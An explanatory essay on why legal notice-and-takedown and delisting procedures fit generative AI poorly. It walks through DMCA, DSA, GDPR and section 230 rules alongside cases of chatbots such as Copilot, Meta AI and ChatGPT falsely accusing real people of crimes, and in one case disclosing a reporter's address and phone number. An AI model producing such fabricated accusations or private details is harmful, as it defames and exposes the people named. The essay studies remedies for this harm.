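# Why notice and takedown fails for generative AI, and what could replace it

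## How takedown and delisting work on stored content

Under notice and takedown, a person tells an online service about an unlawful item and the service removes it. The service is usually an intermediary, which means it only stores or links to content that a user uploaded or another website published. By acting on complaints, the intermediary keeps its safe harbour, a legal rule that shields it from liability for other people's content if it meets set conditions. Search engines also practise delisting, which means removing a link from the results of a search on a person's name while the page stays online.

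Legislators and courts built takedown and delisting for web hosts, social networks and search engines. A generative AI system, such as the model behind ChatGPT or Claude, composes a new answer to each question. A person defamed by an answer may therefore have no stored item to complain about, no outside author to sue and no assurance that the same statement will not appear again. How far the older remedies can apply to AI answers depends on how those remedies work, which is easiest to explain with an invented example.

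Suppose a physiotherapist in Lyon searches for her name and finds a post on a blogging platform in which an anonymous blogger falsely claims that a court convicted her of insurance fraud. The blogger has also copied a photograph she took of herself. She can complain about the photograph as its copyright owner, about the search result as the person it concerns, and about the accusation as defamation. Each complaint falls under different rules and removes something different.

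### The photograph: US copyright law

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, is what most people have in mind when they talk about takedown. It offers safe harbours to services that transmit data, keep temporary copies, store material for users, or link to material, as search engines do. Three of these four kinds of service must act on notices to qualify, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17*; services that merely transmit data need not. For a host, the statute (in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*) requires a notice to contain:

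- the signature of someone with authority to act for the copyright owner;
- the identity of the copyrighted work;
- the identity of the infringing material, with "information reasonably sufficient to permit the service provider to locate" it;
- contact details for the complainant;
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the complainant has authority to act for the owner.

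The location of the material, in practice a web address (URL), matters most. If a notice leaves it out, a court may not count the notice as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. If only formalities are missing, meaning the notice still identifies the work, the material and a way to reach the complainant, the host has to try to contact her before it can disregard the notice.

Once a proper notice arrives, the host must remove the portrait or disable access to it "expeditiously", which section 512 does not define as a number of days. The host should also tell the blogger promptly, or it loses its protection if the blogger brings a claim over the removal. The blogger can respond with a counter-notice, swearing that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. The host then forwards a copy to the physiotherapist and restores the portrait between 10 and 14 business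 days after receiving the counter-notice, unless she files a lawsuit first. A counter-notice must include the sender's name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, so an anonymous blogger may well prefer to leave the picture down. If the physiotherapist wants to sue, she can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to disclose any information it has that identifies the blogger.

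A host that ignores a notice loses its safe harbour for that material and has to defend an ordinary infringement claim, though Section 512 itself imposes no fine. Hosts do not have to look for infringements. In *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, the US Congressional Research Service describes the exchange as a "grand bargain" between creative industries and internet companies.

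A notice to a search engine has to identify the link rather than the material behind it. A search engine that drops a link has no duty under the statute to inform the page's publisher or to restore the link on a counter-notice, because those duties cover only material that a subscriber stored on the provider's own system.

The physiotherapist can probably get her portrait off the platform this way, but the accusation stays up because she does not own the copyright in the blogger's words.

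### The search result: European data protection law

She sends her complaint about the search result to the search engine. The leading case began with Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who found that a Google search for his name brought up two old notices in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. The notices, which a Spanish ministry had ordered the newspaper to publish, announced an auction of his property to recover social security debts. He considered them long out of date, but the newspaper would not delete them. In 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google, and the dispute with Google reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

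In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is responsible for its own use of personal data, separately from the publisher. A search on a name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of a person, which would otherwise be very hard to put together. That can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. The search engine's commercial interest is not enough to justify the intrusion, so the person's rights must be weighed against the public's interest in finding the information. As a general rule the person's rights prevail, but the public's interest can outweigh them depending on how sensitive the information is, how much the public needs it and, above all, the person's role in public life.

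Costeja González did not have to win against the newspaper first, and it did not matter that the newspaper had published lawfully. The CJEU reasoned that copies of a page spread easily to other sites, that some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law, and that a publisher can sometimes rely on a journalism exemption that a search engine does not appear to have. The EU has since put a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, into Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law.

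Delisting removes a link only from the results of searches for a person's name. The page stays online, and a search on other words ("physiotherapist fraud Lyon", say) can still lead to it. Delisting is also limited geographically. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company drops the link from all its European results and uses location signals to hide it from searchers in the requester's own country. A patient in Lyon who searched for the physiotherapist's name would not see the page, but a relative in Chicago would.

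The physiotherapist's problem is a false statement, whereas Costeja González objected to old information that was true. The CJEU dealt with inaccurate information in case C-460/20, in which two managers of a group of investment companies sued Google to delist articles that they said contained inaccurate claims about the group's business. Google replied that it could not tell whether the articles were accurate. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022), the person who asks for delisting must show that the information, or a part of it that is more than minor, is manifestly inaccurate. She need only supply the evidence she can reasonably be expected to find, and she does not need a court judgment against the publisher. If her evidence is sufficient, the search engine must delist. It does not have to investigate for itself, and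 it may refuse if the inaccuracy is not obvious, in which case she can go to a data protection authority or a court.

An official certificate of a clean criminal record would probably satisfy this test, but it is hard to think of a document that would do so if the blogger had written that she injures her patients through carelessness. The court also ruled on thumbnails, the small pictures in image search results. A search engine must assess these separately, considering the informative value of the photograph and any text directly beside it in the results, but not the page it came from. A portrait of a private person with no text beside it has little informative value, so she has a good chance of getting the thumbnail removed even if the link to the page stays.

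### The accusation: the Digital Services Act

The blogger's text is still on the platform. To get it removed, the physiotherapist can turn to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries. The DSA relies on other EU law and national law, here French law, to define illegal content, and does not itself make defamation illegal. Under the safe harbour in Article 6, a host is not liable for what a user stores with it as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and, once it does, acts expeditiously to remove the content or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to trigger the duty to act.

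Article 16 sets out how a complaint gives a host that knowledge. Hosts must let anyone submit a notice electronically. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the notice should contain a reasoned explanation of why the content is illegal, the content's exact electronic location ("such as the exact URL or URLs"), the complainant's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A notice gives the host actual knowledge of the specific item only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This resembles the test of manifest inaccuracy in C-460/20, since under both a private company has to act on clear cases and genuine disputes about facts are left to a court.

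The host must decide in a timely and objective way, tell the physiotherapist what it decided, and give the blogger a statement of reasons if it removes the post and has the blogger's contact details. The Council of the EU's text requires more of larger platforms. For at least six months, either side can challenge the decision through a free internal complaints system, and software alone may not decide the challenge. Either side can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body, though its decisions aren't binding. Unlike the DMCA, the DSA has no rule that restores a post automatically after a set number of days, so the platform has to reconsider whether the complaint was right.

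### Defamation in the United States

The physiotherapist's complaint about the same accusation would achieve much less under US law, which places no general duty on hosts to remove defamatory material, even after a complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Whether that protection covers text from an AI model is a separate dispute. The physiotherapist can sue the blogger, and the platform may choose to delete the post under its own rules.

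Section 230 does not mention notices, so plaintiffs could briefly argue that a service became liable once it knew about a defamatory post. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An unknown person had posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats, and complained to AOL. New posts kept appearing, and he sued AOL for reacting too slowly.

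The court reasoned that liability on notice is a form of the publisher liability that section 230 excludes. It was also concerned that a service liable on notice would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment on each. With so many posts, the service would find it safer to delete whatever anyone complained about, so people could suppress statements they disliked just by complaining. A service would also have a reason not to look at its own content, since looking might give it the knowledge that would make it liable.

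American law therefore provides a takedown procedure for the owner of a holiday photograph but not for someone falsely accused of fraud. In *Safe Harbors and Chilling Effects*, Seltzer compares the two regimes and asks why the law might treat copyright and defamation differently. The court in *Zeran* gave one answer, and the record of copyright takedown since then offers some evidence on whether it was right.

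### Volume, acceptance and a false notice

The largest numbers come from search engines. *A DMCA "Bot War"*, an article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak, breaks down the copyright requests that Google Search handled in 2025. Microsoft publishes half-yearly figures for Bing in *Copyright Content Removal Requests* (2026) and *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests* (2026).

| Requests | Period | URLs | Outcome | Source |
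|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, Google Search | 2025 | over 5 billion | about 54% removed, 35% not in the index, 8% duplicates, 3% no action | TorrentFreak |
| Copyright, Bing | January–June 2026 | 254.7 million | 99.71% accepted | Microsoft |
| European privacy, Google Search | May 2014–February 2025 | 6.8 million | 51.3% of reviewed URLs delisted | Google |
| European and Russian privacy, Bing | January–June 2026 | 46,510 | 45% accepted | Microsoft |

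Bing's acceptance rate for copyright requests excludes those that Microsoft screened out as defective before logging them, so the true rate is lower. Google's 54% understates how often complainants succeed, because Google also blocklists URLs it has not yet indexed to keep them out of future results. It refuses around 3% outright. Most of this work is automated. Link-Busters, which acts for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion URLs in the year, and TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm at Google probably approves removals unless something looks clearly wrong.

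Privacy requests are far fewer, and about half fail. Google reviews them by hand. It delisted 12 URLs about song lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event, which had led to legal proceedings that were later dropped. It did so because the person had been a student at the time and was not involved in any political activity. It refused a serving Bulgarian politician's request to delist 11 articles and posts about allegedly illegal professional practice. Results also vary a lot by country. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft accepted 56% of URLs from the United Kingdom and 22% from Germany. The gap could equally come from different kinds of request or from different standards.

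A process that refuses so few copyright notices will let some false ones through. In March 2026 *Press Gazette*, a British journalism trade publication, published an investigation of Clickout Media, which it accused of buying news websites to promote online casinos. Within days Google had removed the article from its search results. Ponsford traced the removal to a DMCA complaint from an unnamed sender (*Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, 2026). The complaint alleged that the investigation had copied "word for word" a 2024 article in *The Verge* on a similar topic. *The Verge* had not complained, and the investigation was original. Google restored the link on 31 March.

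Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that in June a sender using the name DRF Corporation got another *Press Gazette* story about the same company delisted by claiming that it copied a Reddit post, which was about something else. More than 10,000 requests had come in under that name. Google did not notify *Press Gazette* either time, which is consistent with the gap in section 512 for search engines. Nobody has established who was behind either notice. Google says the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from senders with a record of valid requests, and the volume from firms like Link-Busters makes that believable. But a wrongful request can still remove a publisher's story from search results while people are looking for it.

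Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* attributes abuse of takedown notices to incentives, since a service risks an expensive lawsuit if it wrongly leaves material up but almost nothing if it wrongly removes it. The article concludes that extending liability on notice to other kinds of speech would spread the same abuse, which is close to what the *Zeran* court predicted.

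The episode is evidence against copying section 512 for defamation. It is weaker evidence against takedown in general, because section 512 is unusually lenient toward complainants. Someone who sends a notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the owner, not that the material infringes. Someone who sends a counter-notice must swear that they believe the removal was a mistake. Victims of a knowing misrepresentation can recover damages only if they can find the sender. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, whom Waugh interviewed, wants enforcement of the existing penalties, proof of ownership from anyone who targets a news outlet, and limits on bulk claims. The DSA already requires each notice to include a reasoned explanation.

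### What the procedures take for granted

All of these procedures act on pages and files, but a language model answers without looking up a stored page. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, software runs enormous amounts of text through it, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete. After "In 2019 the physiotherapist", the word "opened" might have a probability of 10% and "defrauded" one of 0.01%, so the draw will occasionally produce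 "defrauded". The same question can therefore produce different answers. In *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT the same question about a deceased professor in two conversations and got two different accounts, both inaccurate. The parameters can also retain some training passages well enough for the model to reproduce them. Many products add retrieval, in which a search fetches documents when the user asks a question and the model writes its answer from them, not always correctly.

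Takedown and delisting both depend on an item having an address. DMCA and DSA notices must locate the material, and delisting works link by link. *A Postscript to my AI Series* (Mass Law Blog, December 2024), a lawyer's blog post, identifies this as a major hurdle to using section 512 against AI models and reports finding no major AI case in which a plaintiff had relied on the takedown provision.

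Notice and takedown also depends on the content having an author other than the host. Someone has to send the counter-notice, receive the statement of reasons or stand as defendant. The *Zeran* court could shield AOL partly because the person who wrote the posts remained liable in principle, even though nobody ever identified them. The safe harbours also distinguish the host from the author. Section 512 protects storage "at the direction of a user", Article 6 covers information that a user of the service supplied, and section 230 concerns information from someone else. Text generated by a company's own model does not obviously fit any of these descriptions.

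Finally, removal has to last, and on the web it doesn't always. Pirate sites move to new addresses, and *Press Gazette* had to get its reporting restored twice. But each copy is a fixed file at some address, and Google can blocklist that address before its crawler reaches the page. If the blogger posts the accusation again somewhere else, the physiotherapist has to send another notice, but she can give the new host the exact address.

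## Why removing one generated answer does not stop the next

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a physiotherapist is trustworthy, and the chatbot answers that a court convicted her of insurance fraud. The accusation has no web address and exists only as text on the patient's screen. Whether a takedown can help the physiotherapist depends on how the model came to produce the accusation.

### Where a harmful answer comes from

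The answer may be memorized output, meaning that the model reproduced a passage of its training data exactly or almost exactly. If the passage came from the blogger's post, the physiotherapist can still pursue the blogger and the platform. But deleting the post does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes model parameters as containing statistical associations between tokens rather than documents or URLs. Models can also paraphrase a training passage, so a search for the blogger's exact sentence would miss some repeats.

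The claim may instead come from a page that the product retrieved. This case is the closest to what takedown was built for, because the page has a URL and an author. In December 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. The summary cited several sources, but *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, described Paul as the winner. Without that post, the answer would probably have been different.

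A synthesized claim appears in no single source. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent decades reporting on criminal trials around Tübingen. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child molester, an escaped psychiatric patient and a man who cheated widows. According to Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these were descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered. Taking down his articles would have removed legitimate journalism, and correcting them would not have helped because the mistake was not in them. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person could count as the author.

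| Kind of output | Item to locate | Author to pursue | Copy to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | The original page, if it is still online | The page's author | The page and the developer's training copy, but the model stays the same |
| Drawn from a retrieved page | The page | The page's author, unless the model misread it | The page and any cached copy |
| Synthesized | None that contains the claim | Nobody outside the provider | None |

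Whether the provider itself counts as the author is a separate legal question, which a Munich court has considered for Google's AI Overviews.

The person complaining often can't tell which row applies. Copilot's answers about Bernklau came with links, but these included YouTube videos about a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. One answer can also fall under more than one row. Copilot also gave out Bernklau's full address and telephone number, which presumably came from a web page.

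### What goes wrong at each step

In a takedown, someone finds the item and notifies the service, the service verifies the complaint and removes the item, and the person who complained confirms that it is gone. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, tried something similar with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. His court complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), gives only his side, but it includes dates and correspondence for most of these steps.

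Starbuck had never used Meta AI. In August 2024 a stranger replied to him on X with a screenshot of an answer in which it linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. If the stranger had kept the answer private, Starbuck could not have found it, because search engines don't index private chats. The answers also kept changing. When he tried the chatbot himself, it stated that he had been arrested for a misdemeanor. Three days later it told a colleague that he had entered the Capitol and filmed inside, and told the president of a think tank that a congressional committee had used the footage. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee during the riot. A notice that identified any one of these answers would not have covered the others. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) makes the same point about section 512, whose procedure suits discrete, stable files and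 not outputs that a system composes on demand and delivers straight to a user.

His lawyer sent Meta a letter with screenshots the same day. Meta's outside counsel replied that an investigation was under way. Facebook support replied that he might wish to contact "the party responsible for posting the content", which makes sense for a Facebook post but not for an answer from Meta's own model. This failure is the easiest to fix, because a provider only needs a complaint form designed for AI answers and staff who read it.

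Verifying that the product produced the text is harder for a model provider than for a host. A host that receives a notice can open the URL and read the post. A provider that receives a screenshot first has to establish that its product wrote the text, because screenshots are easy to fake and asking the same question again may produce a different answer. The provider may have a log, but it belongs to another user's private chat, and the person complaining may not know who that user is. Checking whether the accusation is true is no harder than before, since the physiotherapist's certificate of a clean criminal record would be as useful to a model provider as to a search engine.

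A video platform can delete a file from its database, but training a generative model spreads each example's influence throughout the model, where nobody can easily trace it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in "Notice and Takedown ≠ Machine Unlearning", a section of *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, which records discussions among computer scientists and lawyers. To remove an example, a developer would have to find and cancel all of its effects or retrain the whole model, which can cost millions of dollars. It is also unclear what would count as success, because neither "impact" nor "removal" has a settled definition. Cooper and colleagues speculate that the influence of removed data could resurface if someone later trains the model further on similar data.

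Researchers have done a lot of work on machine unlearning since 2023, so the report's view that it was not yet practical for deployed systems may be out of date, but its contrast with a database still holds. Its argument is about removing training examples, which fits memorized output best. A synthesized claim like the one about Bernklau is harder to remove, because no training example contains the accusation.

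A provider can try to block the claim instead. After the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations against Bernklau disappeared, but Copilot was producing them again a few days later. Starbuck alleges that Meta removed his name from its chatbot's written answers, and that in April 2025 a new voice feature told users he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. Neither account shows why the block failed, though Meta's may have covered only text.

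Search engines faced a milder version of this problem, since they could at least block URLs. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), an English court considered Google's snippets, the short extracts under each link, which had put words like "scam" next to the claimant's trading names. The judge held that Google was not the publisher, partly because it could not "merely press a button" to keep the words from ever reappearing. It could block a URL only after someone had identified it. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, expect OpenAI to have similar trouble guaranteeing that words never recur, although they doubt the judgment is still a good precedent.

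Some AI answers become stored items. A user may publish a chat through a share link, a provider may cache an answer and serve it to many people, or someone may repost the text elsewhere. These copies have a location, so the ordinary procedures apply to them. One X user's screenshots of Meta AI's claims about Starbuck had 1,723 views by the time Starbuck sued. Binns found a clickbait website that quoted him saying words he did not recall saying and gave him a job title at the wrong university. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that ChatGPT invented the quotation. They point out that an injunction against the website would not stop ChatGPT from producing it again. Removing reposts is still worthwhile, because a public page can reach far more people than a private answer and another chatbot may retrieve it.

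### Confirming that the claim has gone

The physiotherapist can confirm that a host has removed a post by opening the URL, but she has to ask a model questions to see whether it still repeats a claim.

Suppose the false claim appears in 1 of every 1,000 relevant answers. If users ask 100,000 relevant questions, the model will repeat the claim 100 times on average. If the victim tests the model 20 times, the chance that she never sees the claim is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so she would almost certainly conclude that the provider had fixed the problem. She would need to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the claim even once.

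If all *n* tests are clean, the same calculation gives the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the rate | Repeats in 100,000 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
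| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. The number of repeats also depends on how many questions people ask. They might ask 100,000 about a politician, but if they ask about a physiotherapist 200 times a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one repeat every five years on average. A claim common enough to damage her practice would be easier to catch. If it appeared in 10% of answers, 20 tests would miss it only 12% of the time.

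The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and that the victim's questions resemble other people's, and neither assumption is safe. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city, five times each and recorded whether the answers named an individual. Answers to the same question tended to agree, with a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per question, this reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. If a victim's tests clustered to the same degree, 300 clean results would count as about 51 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 6%. False accusations may cluster more or less than recommendations do.

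The answers also depended on which model Żatuchin asked and perhaps on the language. Grok named an individual in 38% of answers and Gemini in 9%. In nine pairs of translated questions, the English version produced a name 37% of the time and the local-language version 16%, though nine pairs are too few to rule out chance. A victim who tests one chatbot in French therefore learns little about another's answers in English. Automated checks can also miss names. Żatuchin's original name-matching software could not recognize names that begin with certain accented letters, and it missed one car salesperson in all 19 answers that named them.

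### How much answers vary

Several recent studies asked the same questions repeatedly and compared the sources cited in the answers. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of distinct sources they cite between them. Two answers that each cite ten sources and share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, asked four AI search products the same consumer questions up to ten times within a day. Average similarity ranged from 0.32 to 0.43 by topic. The range was almost the same between consecutive days, so most of the variation came from chance within the systems rather than changes on the web. The brands named varied nearly as much, with similarity scores of 0.33 to 0.48. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports similar figures for the websites cited, from about 0.30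 for Gemini to 0.50 for Perplexity.

Ordinary search also returns different results when a query is repeated, but it varies less than AI search. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice, the similarity between the two sets of results was 0.78 for ordinary Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Changing "what is" to "what's", or adding a question mark, changed the sources in AI Overviews more than repeating the same query did. The more the sources changed, the more the wording of the answer changed.

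Different sources can support the same statement. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared answers generated two months apart and found that they covered largely the same topics even though the sources had changed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to five models ten times each and found that the answers were consistent in meaning for 90% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model. But two answers from Claude on whether HTTPS makes a website safe contradicted each other about what HTTPS guarantees, even though both scored highly for quality.

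Test results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that models changed their choice between runs on 6% to 21% of benchmark questions. The rate depended on the benchmark, whether web search was on, and whether the researchers used the public chat page or the API, the interface for software developers. An expert who tests through the API may measure a different rate from the one the public experiences.

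None of these studies measured how often a model repeats a false accusation about a named person, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. They do suggest that a few tests will probably find a claim the model makes consistently, and that occasional claims are harder to find.

A provider could try to eliminate answers that appear only occasionally by switching off random sampling, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment with this setting, in which an open-weight model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches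 whose size varies with traffic. Batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can tip the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Both birthplaces are correct, but if the 8 answers had contained an accusation, someone running the prompt 20 times would have had an 85% chance of missing it.

When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. With such a system, the physiotherapist would get the same answer whenever she repeated a question, as long as the provider did not change the model or the pages it retrieved. She still could not test every way a patient might phrase the question, or every conversation that might lead up to it.

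## Asking a model provider to erase or correct personal data

A GDPR request looks more promising for the physiotherapist than a takedown notice because it does not need a web address. The law covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and it binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process it. She can write to the chatbot's provider, explain what the chatbot told her patient and ask the company to correct it. The company normally has a month to answer.

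Suppose a carpenter in Lille writes to the same provider because its chatbot's answers about him include his 2003 theft conviction. The answers are accurate, but he was 19 at the time, has not been in trouble since, and would like his customers to stop hearing about it.

### A false accusation and an old conviction

The physiotherapist can rely on Article 5(1)(d), which requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 also gives her the right to demand rectification herself. Her certificate of a clean criminal record should be enough to show that she was never convicted, and the public has no real interest in reading that she was.

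None of this helps the carpenter, because the statement about him is accurate. He needs the right to erasure in Article 17, which applies only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose or has processed it unlawfully. He can also object under Article 21, and the company must then stop processing the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Article 17 makes an exception for processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so someone has to weigh his privacy against the public's interest in knowing, much as the CJEU did in *Google Spain*. He would have a good case because he is a private person and his theft conviction is 23 years old, though running for mayor would weaken it.

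They also want different things from the model. The physiotherapist wants it to stop saying she was convicted of fraud and to keep recommending her practice, while the carpenter wants it to leave out one true fact. Rectification in a database means overwriting a field, but a chatbot has no field for the physiotherapist's criminal record, and she would not want it to tell every patient, unprompted, that she has no fraud conviction. If the provider made the chatbot refuse to discuss either of them, both statements would disappear, but customers could no longer find either business through it.

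### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Both of them can complain about what the chatbot tells people. They can also demand a change to the model if its parameters contain personal data, but European regulators disagree about whether model parameters do.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that large language models do not store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training captures only how such tokens relate to one another. The CJEU has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something they own. In HmbBfDI's view, neither a token like "ller" nor the learned relationships between tokens point to anyone in this way.

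This argument is weak on its own. Individual letters in a newspaper don't point to anyone either, but in the right order they identified Mario Costeja González. The paper has a better argument about cases in which researchers made models reproduce training data. Under CJEU case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI thinks extraction attacks may well fail that test. One team spent only $200 on its queries, but it sent 25 million of them and had to compare the results with nine terabytes of text. That may be disproportionate, but the physiotherapist's patient asked an ordinary question rather than mounting an attack.

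The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took ordinary questions into account five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that authorities must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

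- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data;
- that a user could obtain such data by asking questions, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, can never pass. The opinion also covers inaccurate data that a model infers statistically, which could include the accusation against the physiotherapist if her data was in the training set.

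The EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg paper. However, HmbBfDI cites a position similar to its own that the Danish authority took in 2023.

Another dispute is whether an invented statement is personal data at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The GDPR would presumably cover a sober paragraph about an invented fraud conviction of the physiotherapist, but not a comic poem in which she robs a bank on Mars.

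| What a request can reach | HmbBfDI | EDPB, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answers and users' prompts | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's training dataset | Yes | Yes |
| The model's parameters | No | Yes |

On the Hamburg view, the physiotherapist can demand a correct answer, and an output filter that reliably blocked the accusation would probably be enough. The carpenter could likewise ask for an answer that leaves out his conviction. If the parameters do contain personal data, both can ask for more than a filter, because a filter doesn't remove that data from the model.

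The provider may then reply that changing the model would cost too much. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the legal and technical literature on such requests and finds conflicting answers. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts in principle that the very high cost of retraining can be a reason to refuse erasure. Some legal scholars argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the difficulty of removing one person's data is not a compelling reason to refuse an objection under Article 21. A company could at least partly reconcile these positions by keeping the current model and leaving the person's data out of the next one. That would help the carpenter somewhat, if the conviction does not also appear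 in other people's data. It may not help the physiotherapist, because a model trained on less data about her may be no less likely to invent something.

### The complaints against OpenAI

Two complaints against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raise these questions in practice. The Vienna-based privacy organization noyb filed the first with the Austrian authority in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. Correcting a birth date is about as simple as a correction can be, because there is one right answer and anyone can check it against a document.

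According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and told Schrems that correction was not possible. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. For a public figure, that would also keep much accurate information from the public. noyb says OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it held about him or where it came from, which Article 15 entitles people to know.

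The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that he had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison. No such crime took place. But Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and according to the complaint by noyb (2025), the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. Those details made the story easier to connect to him and perhaps easier to believe. When he complained to OpenAI, he got a standard reply.

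It is unclear how often ChatGPT made this accusation. The Decoder tried to reproduce it with ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, which may have influenced the answer, and noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. noyb told The Decoder that other accounts could produce the same claim but did not share the evidence. A few failed attempts prove little, and the accuracy principle does not require an error to recur a minimum number of times. How often the claim appears still matters for deciding what OpenAI could reasonably do about it.

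By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT and the chatbot had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Web search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the improvement depends on the search running and finding something useful about a man with little public profile. noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model and that hiding it from users is not enough, because the GDPR also applies to data a company only processes internally.

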